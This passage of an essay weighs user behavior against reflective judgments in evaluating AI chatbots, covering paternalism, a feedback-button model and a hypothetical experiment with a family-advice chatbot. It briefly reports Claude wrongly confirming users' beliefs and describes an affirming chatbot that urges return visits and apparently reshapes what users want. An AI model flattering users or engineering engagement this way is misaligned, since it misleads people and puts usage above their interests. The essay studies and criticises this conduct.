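A change in what someone wants isn't bad just because a system caused it. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns shape what people want on purpose. A music app might teach someone to love opera, while a companion chatbot might teach someone to prefer it to his friends. Both people could sincerely say they are glad about the change. Their endorsement is weaker evidence than usual because it may come from the same influence, as with the users who kept believing what Claude had wrongly confirmed.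 Asking people what they want before they start gives a company an answer to compare with the later one, but it doesn't show which is right, since the opera lover would have said before using the app that he had no interest in opera.

### The charge of paternalism

A company that puts considered judgments ahead of behavior will sometimes give people less of what they keep choosing, and some will object that it is treating them like children. The objection is reasonable when people differ for good reasons. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, imagine a diner, Kate, who values a popular restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The popular restaurant takes no reservations, and she has a 50 percent chance of getting a table. An AI that maximized her average satisfaction would choose the popular restaurant, but Kate would rather have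 a certain table at the mediocre one, so overruling her would impose somebody else's attitude to risk.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish an AI that acts as its user's representative, and so copies her attitude to risk, from one that works as a tool with limits set by the developer. In their comparison with human professions, a personal assistant mostly follows the client's wishes, while a lawyer also has to follow professional rules. How much freedom the user should have depends on factors such as the stakes and the effects on other people. By that reasoning, a chatbot should let users decide how blunt it is about their poetry, but not whether it warns them about a dangerous drug combination.

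One reply to the charge of paternalism is that following behavior isn't neutral either. The company chooses which behavior to count, and it designs the buttons, defaults and notifications that influence what people do. Another reply is that a user's reflective judgment is her own, so following it needn't replace her view with the company's. This second reply is weaker when the company surveys a few thousand people and changes the product for everyone, because users who disagree with those surveyed still have other people's judgment imposed on them.

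She needs a way to object, and Shirali's model shows how much a deliberate signal would help. In his therapy-chatbot example, suppose that an affirming conversation is worth 4 to a user and a more challenging one 5, and that affirming conversations last 10 messages and challenging ones 4. The system wants long conversations, and most other users' habits favor affirming ones. Refusing all the affirming ones would get her challenging ones, but with a for the value of an affirming conversation and b for a challenging one, it is worthwhile only if she looks ahead more than

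b / (b − a) = 5 / (5 − 4) = 5 conversations

Now suppose the company adds a button that means "less of this" and takes a small effort, c, to press. Let s be the length of a challenging conversation divided by the length of an affirming one, here 0.4. If c is 0.1, she needs to look ahead only

(b − (a × s − c)) / (b − a) = (5 − (1.6 − 0.1)) / 1 = 3.5 conversations

The button helps because she can say what she wants and still accept up to a share s of affirming conversations. But if those conversations lasted 40 messages, s would be 0.1 and she would have to look ahead 4.7 conversations, almost as far as without the button. In this model, the button is therefore least useful when the content is most absorbing.

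Shirali's result is theoretical and assumes that users know what each kind of conversation is worth to them. Ellis and Huang's participants often lacked even simpler self-knowledge. The button may also get little use, judging by the fewer than 1 percent of people who turned on Meta's setting for hiding like counts. Those who didn't use it wouldn't necessarily be satisfied.

### Going back to the building

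When evidence about a building is puzzling, evaluators can go back to the building with the people who use it. *Post-Occupancy Evaluations and Organizational Learning* (Zimring and Rosenheck, 2001) describes a method from New Zealand called the touring interview. The evaluator walks through the building with its users and asks open questions such as "What works here?", then asks about particular rooms and systems. The report consists mostly of the users' own words, sorted by whether they call for a change to this building or to the guidelines for future ones. An evaluation takes only a few days of work, but different groups talk about different things, so buildings are hard to compare.

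Santa Clara County in California had all of a building's occupants fill out a one-page questionnaire about three months after they moved in. Project managers then spent half a day walking through the building with the facility manager and staff representatives before deciding which requests to deal with first.

Both methods that Zimring and Rosenheck describe are suited to settling conflicts between use and survey answers, though they don't present them for that purpose. An evaluator can stand in an empty meeting room with the people who said they liked it and ask why they never book it. Healey's interviews in Brisbane similarly revealed that people opened the windows because the air conditioning kept failing. An AI company could go through a month of conversations with a consenting user, stopping where she wrote for an hour or left abruptly to ask what she had been trying to do. The company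 wouldn't learn how common each reason was from twenty such interviews, but it would learn what to measure next.

Someone other than the designers should check the results. New York City's School Construction Authority had architects and engineers evaluate the schools they had designed, so that they would have to face the users' reactions. The authority reviewed the evaluations before approving them and made some evaluators redo interviews when it suspected bias. An AI company that interviews its own users has a similar conflict of interest.

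### Five questions to ask in order

The following proposed procedure combines these ideas, but nobody has tested whether companies that use it make better decisions. A company could try it on past product changes whose long-term effects it has recorded, using only the evidence available at the time. The procedure is better suited to choosing between whole versions of a product, where weeks of follow-up are practical, than to scoring single replies. It assumes the company has already ruled out replies that seriously endanger people, however popular they are.

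1. Could the person have done otherwise? If not, her use isn't evidence of a preference, and the company should offer a real alternative before reading anything into it.
2. Who is missing from the data? The company should look for people who left, ignored the survey or refused to take part.
3. Does the use persist when stopping is easy? For a random group of users, the company can remove reminders, autoplay and anything else that makes it harder to stop.
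4. Does the judgment survive delay and information? The company should ask again once people know how things turned out, and check their answers against a measured result if there is one.
5. Has the system shaped the want? The company can compare what people want now with what they wanted before they started, and with what users of another version want.

The order of the questions matters because answering an early one can show that the signals never conflicted. The question about shaped wants comes last because it is the hardest to answer.

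A hypothetical company runs a chatbot that helps people talk through family problems. It randomly assigns 1,000 users to an affirming style and another 1,000 to a direct style that questions their account of events. In the first month, the affirming group averages 12 conversations per person and the direct group 8. The company then surveys everyone who is still using the chatbot, and they all answer. In the affirming group, 50 percent say it helped with their problem, compared with 62 percent in the direct group. The affirming style therefore gets more use but lower stated satisfaction.

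Nobody in the experiment could change styles, so the 12 conversations show that people preferred an affirming chatbot to whatever else they could have done with the time, but not that they preferred it to a direct one. The company therefore offers both styles to a separate group of new users, starting half on each and adding an obvious way to switch. After a month, 55 percent are using the direct style, so people's behavior no longer favors the affirming style when they have the choice.

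The survey also has a problem, because it left out everyone who had quit. The affirming group lost 100 people and the direct group lost 300, some of whom found the chatbot harsh. Among those who stayed, 450 affirming users (50%) and 434 direct users (62%) said the chatbot had helped. If it had helped none of the people who left, the affirming style would be slightly ahead. The company tracks down the people who left and finds that the chatbot helped 20 from the affirming group and 120 from the direct group, many of whom had needed only one conversation. The totals are then 470 and 554 out of 1,000, so the direct style's lead shrinks from 12 points to about 8.

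The company next notices that the affirming chatbot usually ends conversations by asking users to come back that evening and report what happened, while the direct one does so only occasionally. The company repeats the experiment without these requests, and the averages fall to 8 conversations for the affirming style and 7 for the direct one. Most of the extra use had come from the requests. Some people may have been grateful for them, so the extra conversations weren't necessarily a waste of time, but the company can no longer treat them as a sign that the affirming style is better.

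Three months after the original experiment began, the company asks both groups again whether the chatbot helped. By then, most people know how the family problem developed. The share who say it helped has fallen from 47 to 41 percent in the affirming group and stayed at 55 percent in the direct group. The company also asks whether they had the difficult conversation they had been planning with their relative. In the affirming group 30 percent say they did, compared with 45 percent in the direct group. A family can stay estranged after good advice, but such bad luck should be about equally common in two randomly assigned groups.

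When they signed up, 30 percent of users in each group said they mainly wanted someone to listen, and the rest wanted help solving the problem. Three months later, 50 percent of the affirming group mainly wanted someone to listen, compared with 32 percent of the direct group. The affirming style probably changed what some people wanted, so the company shouldn't count their new preference as independent support for that style.

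Given these answers, the company should make the direct style the default, soften it for the people who found it harsh, and keep the affirming style one tap away. It should offer the affirming style first to anyone who asks for a listener when signing up. If the affirming group had kept coming back without the requests and had still said three months later that the chatbot helped, the company would have had better reason to make the affirming style the default.

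That leaves roughly a fifth of the affirming group, who came for a solution and now want a listener. Some may have learned that their problem had no solution, and others may have grown used to hearing that they were right. The company can review some of these users' old conversations with them and ask what changed their minds. If it still can't tell which explanation applies, it should let them keep their current style, make the other one easy to try, and ask again in a few months.
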